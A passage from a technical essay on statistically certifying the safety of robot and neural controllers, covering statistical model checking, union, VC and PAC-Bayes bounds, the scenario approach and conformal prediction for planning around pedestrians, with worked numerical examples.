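A certificate for 30 steps does not bound the probability of failure by step 31. The engineer also cannot double the bound to cover 60 steps, because every test run began on the centreline with the robot facing straight ahead, while the second 30 steps begin wherever the first 30 ended, perhaps in the far-left band.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a lower bound on performance from truncated runs remains valid for an infinite horizon when extra time can only improve the score. An upper bound on failure from truncated runs does not carry over, because extra time can only add failures. For example, the taxiing robot is certain to fail eventually, even if it never fails in a 30-step run.

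*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) explains what is needed to cover an unlimited horizon. In its example, a run either reaches a target state or starts moving back and forth between two other states. If those two states have no exit, the probability of reaching the target is 0.5. If they have an exit to the target, however improbable, every run that enters them eventually takes it, so the probability is 1. No finite run can rule out an exit of arbitrarily small probability.

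One way to decide when a simulation can stop is to assume a smallest transition probability. Suppose a run keeps moving between two states, and every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If the run has visited both states 500 times, the probability that it has missed an exit is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The simulator can then end the run and treat the two states as a trap. Earlier methods that used both this assumption and the number of states needed runs whose length grew exponentially with the size of the model. The smallest probability is easy to read from the text of a model written as a program, but it's hard to see how anyone could establish one for a physical robot. For most certificates, it is more honest to state the horizon.

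### Choices that the model leaves open

A simulator can produce a run only if every choice in the model is resolved. The controller makes its own choices, but the model may contain others. For example, a second vehicle at the edge of the taxiway may cross or wait, and nobody knows how often it does each. D'Argenio and colleagues observe that many statistical model checkers implicitly choose uniformly at random in such cases. A certificate from one of these tools therefore applies to a driver who is equally likely to cross or wait at every step, and a real driver could be much more dangerous.

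An engineer can instead test many different strategies for the second vehicle. In lightweight strategy sampling, a 32-bit number stands for a complete strategy. At each choice, the simulator combines this number with the current state, hashes the result and uses the hash to pick the action. The same number always gives the same action in the same state, so the simulator doesn't need to store a table of choices. *A Statistical Model Checker for Nondeterminism and Rare Events* (Budde, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2018) presents modes, a simulation tool for models with such open choices and for rare failures.

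Sampling strategies can show that a system is dangerous but cannot certify that it is safe. If one sampled strategy leads to failure in at least 5% of runs, the worst strategy is at least that bad. But the sample may miss the worst strategy even when every sampled one looks safe, which D'Argenio and colleagues call a fundamental limitation of the approach. A model with three actions in each of 21 states already has more memoryless strategies than there are 32-bit numbers (about 4.3 billion).

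Testing more strategies makes a false bound more likely. If an engineer tests 1,000 strategies at 99% confidence each, about ten of the bounds could be false. Dividing the allowed error probability β by 1,000 for each strategy restores 99% confidence that all the bounds hold. Certifying a failure probability of at most 0.1% then takes about 11,500 failure-free runs per strategy instead of 4,603.

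Computing the worst case over all strategies requires a model that a program can analyse as well as run. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) improves the statistics of a method that estimates an interval for every transition probability from samples and then computes bounds over all choices of action. A shield can also use these intervals. However, the program has to store the whole model and gather data on all the transitions that matter, so the method loses the main advantage of plain simulation.

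### Neural controllers and the simulator as a model

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, the method that brought these techniques to neural controllers. The simulator runs a Markov decision process (MDP) in which the network chooses every action, so the results apply only to that network.

The method's developers tried it on Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid has to reach a finish line without hitting a wall. To imitate a slippery road, they gave each attempt to accelerate or brake a 20% chance of failing. They estimated the probability of crashing from every starting position on the track, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. On a small track, the network crashed less than 10% of the time from most positions, but on two larger tracks it crashed more than half the time from many positions.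 Between 70,000 and 90,000 training games, the network's average score rose slightly, but the tests showed that its probability of finishing from one area near the start fell below 25%.

Other researchers could then test a network during training and train it further in the regions where it did badly. But the early tools required a formal model of the task, which few developers of learned controllers have. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues call this requirement impractical. Their tool works through Gymnasium, a common programming interface for reinforcement-learning simulators, so it can test a controller in the simulator used to train it.

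Testing by simulation doesn't require a formal model, but the simulator still has to be correct. A simulator is a model written as a program, and its physics and random disturbances are assumptions, like the 0.9 in the shield's MDP. The certificate therefore applies to the simulator, just as the shield's proof applies to its MDP. If the taxiing robot obeys less often on the tarmac than in the simulator, a million simulated runs will still estimate the simulator's failure probability instead of the real one, and more runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

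An engineer who is unsure of the simulator's settings can vary them. Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw the unknown parameters at random, use statistical model checking to evaluate the model at each draw, and fit a formula that predicts the result for other values (*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*). Their guarantee covers all but a fraction ε of the parameter values, weighted by the distribution the engineer chose. If the robot's obedience rate is drawn uniformly from 80% to 100% and ε is 5%, the guarantee could exclude every rate from 80% to 81%, and the robot's actual rate on a wet taxiway might fall in that range.

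Tests on the real machine avoid the simulator's assumptions, but they are expensive, and it is harder to make the trials independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because the robot runs continuously between them. Even if the trials are independent, 50 without a violation show only that the violation probability is at most 5.8%, at 95% confidence. An engineer who needs a bound of 0.1% must either run about 3,000 real trials without a violation or argue from measurements that the controller fails at least as often in the simulator as on the machine.

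## Certifying a controller that was chosen with the data

Training usually produces many candidate controllers, and engineers want to certify the one that did best in testing. Suppose an engineer tests 100 networks for 300 runs each and picks one that never failed. If every network has a violation probability of 1.5%, each has only a 1.1% chance of completing its 300 runs without a failure. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 66%, if they fail independently. Under the zero-failure rule, the engineer would certify that network for ε = 1% with 95% confidence, and the certificate would be false. The rule assumes that the engineer chose the controller before seeing the runs.

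The simplest remedy is to test the chosen network on 300 fresh runs that had no influence on the choice. Other methods use the same data to choose the controller and to certify it. They are useful when fresh data are scarce, but the bound has to account for the controller having been chosen with that data.

### Paying for the number of candidates

An engineer who tests M candidates can divide β by M, just as for the many strategies of the second vehicle. This correction is called a union bound, and it holds even if all the candidates face the same test conditions and tend to fail together. Putting β/M into the zero-failure rule, and using the fact that −ln(1−ε) is at least ε, gives a number of clean runs that is always enough:

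N ≥ (ln M + ln(1/β)) / ε.

For ε = 1% and β = 5%, 100 candidates need 761 runs each, and a million candidates need 1,682 each. If the best candidate failed a few times, the bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula with β/M in place of β.

With the union bound, the number of runs per candidate grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, but every candidate has to complete all of them. For 100 candidates that means 76,100 runs, whereas choosing with 300 runs each and then testing the winner on 300 fresh ones takes 30,300. The union bound makes more sense when recorded test conditions are scarce and a simulator can replay them for every candidate.

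M must also include every controller that the data could have selected, which for a trained network is an enormous number. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents the classical result for finite classes in terms of description length. A controller that takes b bits to write down is one of at most 2ᵇ, so ln M is about 0.69b. A small network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 320,000 bits, and certifying it for ε = 1% would need about 22 million clean runs. After 100,000 clean runs, the formula would bound its violation probability at 222%. The calculation covers every possible setting of the weights, the vast majority of which training would never reach. If the engineer fixes a coding scheme in advance, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits would need about 70,000 clean runs for the same ε.

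If the weights can take any real value, M is infinite and the union bound fails. Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory instead counts the patterns of passes and failures that the controllers can produce on the data. For example, a robot might brake when an obstacle comes within x metres, and each trial might have a minimum braking distance that would have been enough. Although x can take infinitely many values, N trials give at most N+1 patterns, because a larger x passes every trial that a smaller one passes. The VC dimension is the largest number of trials on which a class of controllers can produce every combination of passes and failures. The number of patterns grows at most like N raised to this dimension, which is 1 for the braking robot.

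The constants in VC bounds are large. A standard version requires about 3,600 clean trials to certify the braking robot for ε = 1% with 95% confidence, although the robot has only one adjustable number. For neural networks, the VC dimension generally grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) criticise an earlier guarantee for networks used as safety proofs on similar grounds, because the guarantee grows linearly with the number of parameters and exponentially with the dimension of the sample space.

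### Bounds for a distribution over policies

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on how far training moves the controller from its starting point. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a distribution P₀ over policies, such as random weights centred on an initial network. Training replaces P₀ with a new distribution P, and the machine draws its policy from P at the start of each run. If every run has a cost between 0 and 1, a standard form of the bound holds with confidence 1−β:

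expected cost ≤ average cost on the data + √[(D + ln(2√N/β)) / (2N)].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from P₀. It is zero if training changes nothing, and it grows as P moves away from P₀.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this framework to robots that train on a set of example environments and must then cope with new ones. Their algorithms choose P to minimise the bound, so training balances performance on the examples against distance from P₀. They used these algorithms in simulation for obstacle avoidance and for grasping with neural networks, and on a real Parrot Swing drone that flew among obstacles.

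The bound gets looser as the network grows if training moves each weight equally far. Suppose a failed run counts as 1 and a safe run as 0, and the trained policies fail in 5% of 1,000 example environments. If a policy has 20 weights, and training shifts the centre of each by one standard deviation without changing the spread, D is 10 and the bound on the failure probability is 14.7% with 99% confidence. If a network has 10,000 weights and each moves just as far, D is 5,000 and the bound is 163%. Starting with a wider distribution would reduce D, but the trained weights would then have to be noisier too, and a noisy policy usually fails more often.

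The bound also applies only to the policy that draws its weights at random, so it does not cover a network deployed with the average weights instead.

### Designing against sampled constraints

The scenario approach gives much tighter bounds for a narrower class of designs. Suppose the braking robot's engineer measures the necessary braking distance in 299 trials and sets x to the largest. The violation probability can exceed 1% only if all 299 trials missed the worst 1% of conditions, which happens with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So certifying a violation probability of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes no more trials than it would for a fixed controller, even though the data determined x. The VC bound required about 12 times as many.

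In general, a design consists of d numbers, written together as x. Each scenario δ is one sampled instance of whatever is uncertain, such as the grip of the ground or the wind, and X_δ is the set of designs that work in that scenario. The engineer draws N scenarios and solves

minimise cᵀx, subject to x ∈ X_δ for each of the N sampled scenarios.

The problem must be convex, so if two designs work in a scenario, every design on the line segment between them works too. The cost must be linear, but an extra variable can stand for any convex cost.

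*The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) bases its analysis on support constraints, which are scenarios whose removal changes the solution. For the braking robot, the only support constraint is the trial with the longest distance. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, however many scenarios the engineer samples.

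This follows from Helly's theorem in geometry. If a finite number of convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d+1 of them have no point in common. The designs with a lower objective value than the solution form a convex set, and none of them satisfies all N constraints, so the theorem applies to this set together with the constraints. The d+1 sets must include the set of lower-value designs, because the constraints all share the solution. The other d constraints are therefore enough to rule out every design with a lower value. If the solution is unique, the engineer could delete the remaining scenarios and get the same answer.

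Those remaining scenarios can then serve as a test. The solution comes from d scenarios, and the other N−d had the chance to contradict it but did not. The data also determined which d scenarios those were, and an earlier bound from 2006 allowed for this by adding up the error probabilities for every possible set of d. For the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points, which has three variables, it put the chance of missing more than 1% of future points at no more than 48.4, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Campi and Garatti instead worked out the exact distribution of the violation probability for problems that always have d support constraints, and proved that all other convex problems do at least as well. Their bound is

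P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

For the strip, this gives 1 in 100,000.

The right-hand side is the Clopper–Pearson formula for d−1 failures in N runs. So a design with ten variables that satisfies every scenario gets the same certificate as a fixed controller that failed nine of N fresh test runs.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, give a rule that is easier to calculate:

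N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 40 × (13.8 + 10), so 953 scenarios are enough. Solving the binomial formula numerically reduces the number to 643. Using all 643 for the design guarantees the certificate. Splitting them into 373 for design and 270 for testing does not, even though 270 clean runs would certify a fixed controller. If the problem always has ten support constraints, a controller designed with 373 scenarios would pass the test without a failure only about 0.4% of the time.

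The control example is a compensator that uses the two latest measurements of a disturbance to cancel its effect on a machine with four uncertain parameters. The design has three variables: two gains and the largest output variance across the scenarios, which the engineer wants to minimize. With ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the rule requires 5,206 sampled machines. The resulting compensator keeps the variance below 1.16 on all but at most 1% of machines. A compensator designed for the typical machine did better on that machine, but its variance exceeded 1.16 on some others.

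A certificate can hold even when the engineer's beliefs about the machine are wrong. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021), in *The scenario approach*, show this with a strip that predicts the severity of a disease from a measurement. They fitted straight strips to 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 patients, first with a curved relationship between measurement and severity and then with a straight one. The strips had to be wider to fit the curved data, but their probability of missing a new patient had the same distribution in both cases. The wrong assumption about the shape made the predictions less useful, but the certificate still held.

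### Dropping the worst scenarios

A single freak scenario can force a very cautious design. If one of the braking trials took place on spilled oil, the robot would brake absurdly early everywhere. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, allow the engineer to remove k scenarios and solve the problem again, which lowers the cost but raises the risk. As Dietrich and colleagues state the result, the certificate then requires

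C(k+d−1, k) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ⁺ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

Each discarded scenario counts as one more failure in the sum, and the factor in front accounts for the freedom to choose which ones to discard. For the braking robot, d is 1 and the factor is 1. The engineer may drop the worst trial if she collects 473 trials instead of 299. With ten variables and ten discarded scenarios, the factor is 92,378. The certificate with ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶ then needs about 1,290 scenarios, roughly twice as many as with none discarded.

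The final design must violate every discarded scenario. The engineer can choose which scenarios to discard by any method, such as a quick greedy search that removes the scenario whose removal improves the objective most at each step, and the certificate holds even if the chosen set is not the best one.

### Judging the design after solving it

The number of variables can greatly overstate how much the design depends on the data. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (2025) notes that the bound can be quite conservative when there are few support constraints for the number of variables. The "wait-and-judge" method solves the problem first and then finds the complexity k, the smallest number of scenarios that would have produced the same solution. The bound is ε(k) = 1−t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

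(β/N) · Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ.

With 1,000 scenarios and 99.9% confidence, the earlier formula gives a bound of about 45% for a design with 400 variables. If only ten scenarios determine the solution, the new bound is 2.85%. A problem with ten variables would have had a bound of 2.25%, so not fixing the complexity in advance raises the bound only slightly. However, the engineer can't promise a particular ε before seeing the solution.

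Campi and colleagues simulated a 400-variable problem of this size 100,000 times for each of two distributions. The risks were quite different for the two distributions, but in both cases the complexity predicted the risk to within a narrow band.

In convex problems, the solution only just satisfies the constraints of every scenario that determines it, so these scenarios are easy to find. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, automates the calculation. When several sets of scenarios could reproduce the solution, the toolbox's count may be higher than the true complexity, but the certificate remains valid because a higher count only raises the bound.

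The data used to design a controller can also certify properties that the design did not aim for. In *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026) count the scenarios that determine the design (its complexity) together with those in which the finished design lacks the extra property. Suppose an engineer designs a taxiing controller to stay within 8 metres of the centreline in 1,000 scenarios, ten of which determine the design. If the controller strays beyond 1.5 metres in five scenarios, the total is at most 15, and the probability of breaking the stricter limit is at most 3.6%, with 99.9% confidence. The engineer needs no new test, provided that they chose the stricter limit before looking at the data.

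### Problems that are not convex

The constraints on a neural network's weights are almost never convex, so a network with d weights may depend on far more than d scenarios. Campi and colleagues give a small example with two variables and a complexity of six. The task is equivalent to finding the point on a line that is farthest from six obstacles. If the gaps between the obstacles are about equal, removing any obstacle creates a larger gap and moves the best point, so the solution depends on all six obstacles, including those far from it.

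The wait-and-judge bound still holds, because it uses the measured complexity and does not need a limit of d. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to non-convex problems and to decision rules that do not optimise anything. For the bound above, Carè and colleagues list three conditions on the rule that turns scenarios into a design:

- The order of the scenarios must not affect the design.
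- Adding scenarios that the design already handles must leave it unchanged.
- Adding a scenario that it does not handle must change it.

Ordinary network training violates the second condition, because adding a run to the training data usually changes the weights slightly, even if the network already handled that run. Rickard and colleagues therefore built a training algorithm that keeps track of a set of runs that is enough to reproduce its result. Their bound depends on the size of that set instead of the number of weights.

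Finding the complexity of a non-convex design can be slow because the number of subsets to search may grow exponentially with N. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) reports an average of 4 hours and 33 minutes to compute the bound for a one-day electricity generation plan. A bound based on the complexity of an easier related problem took half a millisecond, and the slower bound was tighter only in some months. When runs are easy to collect, a fresh test set is likely to be the better choice for a neural controller.

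### What the scenarios have to represent

All the scenario bounds assume that the scenarios are i.i.d. and come from the distribution the machine will operate under in use. Consecutive measurements rarely satisfy these assumptions, but Campi and colleagues describe ways to get closer. An engineer can split a long recording into episodes wherever the system restarts, or replace raw measurements with forecast errors, which are often much less dependent on each other.

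Campi, Garatti and Prandini point out that the distribution may only express how much weight the engineer gives to different cases, rather than how often they occur. Their compensator certificate used machines drawn uniformly from a mathematical range, but the real machines may cluster in the part of that range the certificate leaves out. The guarantee for simulator settings from Chi and colleagues has the same weakness.

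We must also be able to use each scenario to determine how any possible design would have performed in it. A recorded gust of wind meets this requirement if a simulator can replay it for another controller. A recorded run of the old controller generally can't be reused this way, because a different controller would have steered the robot into different states. Campi and colleagues regard data that depend on the controller's actions as an open problem, since such data also violate the independence assumption.

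Redesigning on the same scenarios is another form of selection. In the disease example, a strip around a straight line has three variables and a bound of 10.8%. A strip around a parabola has four variables and a bound of 12.5%. Each bound alone holds with 99.9% confidence. An analyst who fits both strips and keeps the narrower one can still use its bound, but the confidence drops to 99.8%. With M possible designs, each with confidence 1−β on its own, the confidence drops to 1−Mβ.

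M can be much larger than the number of designs the analyst tries. If the analyst looks at each result and picks one of five possible changes, ten rounds could lead to nearly ten million final designs. With β = 10⁻⁶ the certificate would be worthless, but with β = 10⁻¹⁰ its confidence would still be 99.9%. An analyst who did not keep track of the possible changes can't calculate M and needs fresh runs to certify the final controller.

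## Planning with calibrated prediction errors

A robot crossing a busy square has to plan around people whose movements it can only predict. Its planner can allow for errors in these predictions by leaving extra room. Conformal prediction sets the size of this margin by measuring prediction errors on new recordings. The margin's size is the only number the data determine here, whereas in the scenario approach they may determine every variable of a design.

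### From held-out errors to a safety radius

Split conformal prediction takes its name from the way it splits the recordings into a training set and a calibration set. Suppose each recording shows the pedestrians on the square for 30 time steps. The engineer has 99 recordings for calibration and accepts an error probability α of 5%. The procedure is then:

1. Train a predictor on other recordings, and leave it unchanged from then on.
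2. Run the predictor on each calibration recording and compare its predictions with where the pedestrians actually went.
3. Give each recording one score, the largest distance between a predicted and an actual position over all pedestrians and all 30 steps.
4. Sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the radius C.
5. Make the planner stay at least C plus the required safety distance away from every predicted position.

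If C is 0.8 metres and the required distance is 0.5 metres, the planner keeps the robot at least 1.3 metres from each predicted position. A robot that follows its plan can then come within 0.5 metres of a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is more than 0.8 metres from their predicted position.

With K calibration recordings, the radius is the score at rank (K+1)(1−α), rounded up. For α = 5% and 18 recordings, the rank is 19, but there are only 18 scores, so the radius is infinite. A finite radius at this α therefore requires at least 19 recordings.

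The predictor may be a neural network of any size, and the guarantee doesn't depend on its accuracy. A poor predictor produces a large radius, which may leave the robot no path through the crowd, a failure roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

The guarantee also covers only what the score measures. *Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty-Aware Planning with Diffusion Dynamics Model*, by Sun, Jiang and colleagues, calibrates the reward that a planned path earns, for instance in a maze. Its intervals show how much reward a plan is likely to earn, but not how close the path will come to a wall.

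### The rank argument

Add the score of the new scene to the 99 calibration scores, and assume for simplicity that no two of the 100 scores are equal. Because the scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds C only if at least 95 calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is between 96 and 100. Those are five ranks out of 100, so

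P(new score ≤ C) = 95%.

Ties can only raise the coverage. When (K+1)(1−α) is not a whole number, rounding up also raises it, by less than 1/(K+1).

### What one calibration set delivers

This 95% is marginal coverage, an average over calibration sets. Once the engineer has the 99 recordings, C is fixed, and so is its coverage for new scenes, though the engineer doesn't know it. This coverage is the fraction of all possible scores that lie below C. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the corresponding fractions for the 99 recorded scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. C is the 95th smallest score, so its coverage is the 95th smallest of these 99 fractions, which follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution.

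The mean of Beta(95, 5) is 95%, as the rank argument requires, and its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give less than 95% coverage, and 2.5% give less than 90%. Calibration-conditional coverage concerns the lower tail of this distribution.

An engineer who wants the conditional guarantee can use a higher rank. With 99 recordings, the second-largest score gives at least 95% coverage with 96% confidence, and the largest gives it with 99.4% confidence. Calculating the rank exactly requires fewer recordings than using the simple correction, based on Hoeffding's inequality, in the survey by Lindemann and colleagues. For 95% coverage with 99% confidence, the exact calculation needs only 90 recordings, while the correction gives an infinite radius until there are about 960.

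A proper test of a marginal claim needs more than one calibration set. Lindemann and colleagues ran 500 experiments with a simulated robot that locates two targets through noisy sensors, drawing new calibration data each time. With a 95% target, coverage ranged from 94.7% to 96.3%, depending on the size of the calibration set. Testing a single calibration set on many new scenes measures only that set's coverage.

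One clear advantage of marginal coverage is that it needs very little data. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses it to tune a system that warns drivers when another car is about to come too close. Calibration uses only dangerous situations, so the guarantee limits the share of dangers that pass without a warning. Suppose an engineer has recordings of 30 dangerous situations and sets the warning threshold just high enough to catch them all. By the rank argument, the system misses the next danger with probability 1/31, or 3.2%. If the engineer had fixed the threshold beforehand and it had caught all 30, the zero-failure rule would show only that the system misses at most 9.5% of dangers, with 95% confidence.

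Both figures are correct, but the 3.2% is an average over calibration sets. About 21% of sets of 30 would produce a system that misses more than 5% of dangers. Luo and colleagues argue that the marginal guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one such danger, better than a company with a large fleet. The company has to worry about failures that occur together. In two sets of real driving data, they found little correlation between failures. But cars that share a threshold also share a calibration set, and if that set was unlucky, they all have the same high miss rate.

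### Covering the whole trajectory

It may seem more natural to calculate a separate radius for each of the 30 steps, each with 95% coverage. But the robot needs all 30 predictions to be good enough at once. If misses at different steps were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Prediction errors on successive steps are usually related, since a pedestrian who has turned off the predicted path tends to stay off it. The chance of at least one miss depends on how the errors are related, and the 30 separate guarantees show only that it is between 5% and 100%.

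One solution is to divide α by the number of steps. If each of 30 radii has an error probability of 5%/30, or about 0.17%, the union bound guarantees at least 95% coverage for the whole trajectory. This requires at least 599 calibration recordings, because the rank formula gives no finite radius with fewer.

With the largest-error score in step 3, 19 recordings are enough because each recording still contributes just one score. However, the radius is the same at every prediction step, although predictions usually get worse further into the future. The engineer can correct for this by dividing each error by the typical error at that step before taking the largest. The rank argument still applies as long as the typical errors come from the training recordings.

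### Planning experiments

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines these radii with a planner that looks several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Because the planner predicts again before every move, its safety proof needs only the one-step-ahead prediction errors to stay within their radii throughout the run. The proof also assumes that the planner can always find a path that respects the margins. If it can't, the robot is in the same position as a shielded controller in a stuck state.

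The approach also assumes that the robot's movements do not affect how pedestrians behave. If people step aside for the robot or stop to look at it, recordings made without the robot are no longer exchangeable with the behavior it will encounter. There are corrections for this kind of shift in the data, but they require assumptions of their own.

The first experiment used 4,500 simulated scenes with three pedestrians, including 2,000 scenes for calibration and 500 for testing. The planner had to cover 20 steps, or two and a half seconds, with α = 5%. The errors of all the predictions made at the start stayed within their radii in 498 of the 500 test scenes. That is 99.6%, compared with the guaranteed 95%, so the union bound made the radii larger than necessary. Replanning at every step lowered the average cost, a measure of speed and distance, from 414 to 367.

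The second experiment put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs. The test departed from the theorem's conditions in several ways, though Lindemann and colleagues present the result as confirmation of the theorem. Each run lasted 60 steps, but they divided α by 30 because they had only 1,500 calibration recordings, so the union bound guarantees 90% coverage over the full run instead of 95%. For each look-ahead time, they also used the smallest radius found at any point in the run. They penalized the planner for breaching the margin instead of forbidding it, because the simulated car did not move exactly as the planner's model predicted.

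The violation count is still good evidence because it doesn't depend on those conditions. For one violation in 100 independent runs, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.7% on the violation probability at this simulated intersection.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) compares three ways to divide risk among prediction steps. A slightly inaccurate linear model predicts the output of a simulated machine four steps ahead, and 120 calibration runs set a margin for each step. The total risk is always 22%, but the risk allowed per step rises from 4% to 7% in one version, stays at 5.5% in another, and falls from 7% to 4% in the last.

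Over 1,000 repetitions with new calibration data, the output left the predicted band in about 6% of runs on average, whichever version set the margins. This is far below 22% for two reasons. First, the 22% limit holds with 91% to 93% confidence, so it has to allow for unlucky calibration sets. By the rank argument, the average risks of the four steps add up to only 10/121, or 8.3%. Second, misses at several steps often happen in the same run, and the sum counts them separately, which accounts for the remaining difference.

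Calafiore then had a planner choose the largest constant input that would keep the predicted output below a limit with the margins included.

| Risk allowed over the four steps | Mean input chosen | Mean probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| Equal | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| Falling | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The output climbs towards the limit during each run, so the margin at the last step matters most. Allowing less risk at that step makes the plan safer but slower, although the total risk stated on the certificate stays the same.

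These violation rates come from one simulated system, and the 22% guarantee does not cover them. The calibration runs had random starting points and random inputs, but the planned runs all started at 0.1 with an input the planner chose, so they are not draws from the calibration distribution. A system whose model was least accurate near the planned inputs could have had much higher violation rates.

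Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, directly address the freezing robot problem by adjusting the error level so that the planner can still find a path in a crowded scene. But the rank argument applies to a level that the engineer fixes in advance, so a level that depends on the scene needs a separate proof.

### Coverage in every situation

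A planner needs good coverage in the current scene, which marginal coverage does not guarantee. Suppose 90% of crossings are in daylight, where the radius covers 99% of trajectories, and 10% are at dusk, where it covers only 59%. The average is 95%, so the certificate is true, but it is little use to people crossing at dusk.

The survey by Lindemann and colleagues states that no method can guarantee 95% coverage in every individual situation without further assumptions. A very specific situation, such as a ball rolling onto the square at a particular speed and angle, might have a probability of one in a million. The 99 calibration recordings will then almost certainly contain no example of it, so the method must return the same radius whether people in that situation walk on as usual or run off in any direction, however far. To guarantee 95% coverage for every possible kind of behaviour,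 the radius would have to be large enough for people who run any distance at all, which means it would have to be infinite.

When situations vary continuously, every exact situation is at least this rare, so the argument applies to all of them. More data would not help, because there can always be a situation too rare for a finite set of recordings to cover. The argument fails only if something rules out such sudden changes in behaviour, for instance if there are only a few possible situations, or if pedestrians are known to behave similarly in similar scenes.

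A practical compromise is to define a few groups of situations in advance and calibrate each separately. With 19 or more recordings at dusk, the engineer can guarantee 95% coverage for dusk as a whole. Luo and colleagues do this when they calibrate only on dangerous situations. The coverage is still an average over the situations within each group, though.

The radius can also vary with the scene. The engineer trains a second model to predict how large the error will be, and the score is the actual error divided by this prediction. In each new scene, the planner multiplies the calibrated value by the predicted error, so it leaves more room where prediction is difficult. This often makes coverage more even between situations, but it still guarantees only marginal coverage.

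### Where the statistical methods meet

For ε = 5% and β = 1%, the zero-failure rule requires 90 clean runs. As with the braking robot, 90 trials are also enough to set a single design variable to the largest value found. The largest of 90 calibration scores can serve as a safety radius for the same reason. Each certificate is false only if all 90 samples missed a set of bad conditions with a probability of more than 5%, and the chance of that is at most

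0.95⁹⁰ = 0.0099.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that the match extends to lower ranks. Choosing a radius from ranked scores is a scenario problem with one variable, in which the engineer minimises the radius after discarding the r largest scores. If V is the probability that a new score exceeds the radius, then for N samples from a continuous distribution

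P(V > ε) = Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ.

This is an equality, so no proof can tighten it. It is also the Clopper–Pearson sum for r failures in N runs. V has the distribution Beta(r+1, N−r), with mean (r+1)/(N+1). The robot on the square uses the 95th of 99 scores, so r is 4 and the mean is 5/100, which matches the marginal guarantee.

O'Sullivan and colleagues also apply the rank argument to scenario designs. Suppose a problem with d variables always has d support constraints, the scenarios whose removal changes the solution. If one new scenario is added to the N in the sample, it can violate the original design only if it is a support constraint of the enlarged problem. Since d of the N+1 scenarios are support constraints and every ordering is equally likely, the new scenario is one of them with probability d/(N+1). For ten variables and 643 scenarios, the average violation probability is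 about 1.6%. The scenario certificate for the same design only bounds the violation probability by 5%, but it does so with 99.9999% confidence.

Calafiore extends this argument to designs that discard r scenarios. A new scenario can violate the design only if, when added to the problem, it would be discarded or be needed to determine the solution, so the average violation probability is at most (r+d)/(N+1). The argument doesn't need convexity, provided that removing a scenario that is neither discarded nor needed leaves the design unchanged. It bounds only the average violation probability, and a certificate with a stated confidence still requires the stronger assumptions of the scenario approach.

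The methods differ in what the engineer has to fix before seeing the data.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Determined by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The controller or prediction set | The bound |
| Conformal prediction | The predictor, the score and the rank | The radius |
| Scenario approach with discards | The cost, the variables and the number of discards | The whole design |

Only the scenario approach lets an engineer use the same samples both to choose a design with many variables and to certify it. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this property for prediction sets. It points out that fitting an interval predictor by linear programming is a convex scenario problem, in which each input-output pair is one scenario. The engineer can then adjust the shape of the prediction set as well as its size. This flexibility requires more samples, and for ε = 5% and β = 1%, a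 set with ten adjustable numbers needs about 370 instead of 90.

Dietrich and colleagues compared the methods on sets meant to contain the future states of a chaotic oscillator. Each set had a fixed shape, and the methods adjusted only its size. With 1,047 samples, and with α and ε both at 5%, the scenario method discarded six samples, whereas the conformal rank formula leaves out 51, so the conformal set shrank much more.

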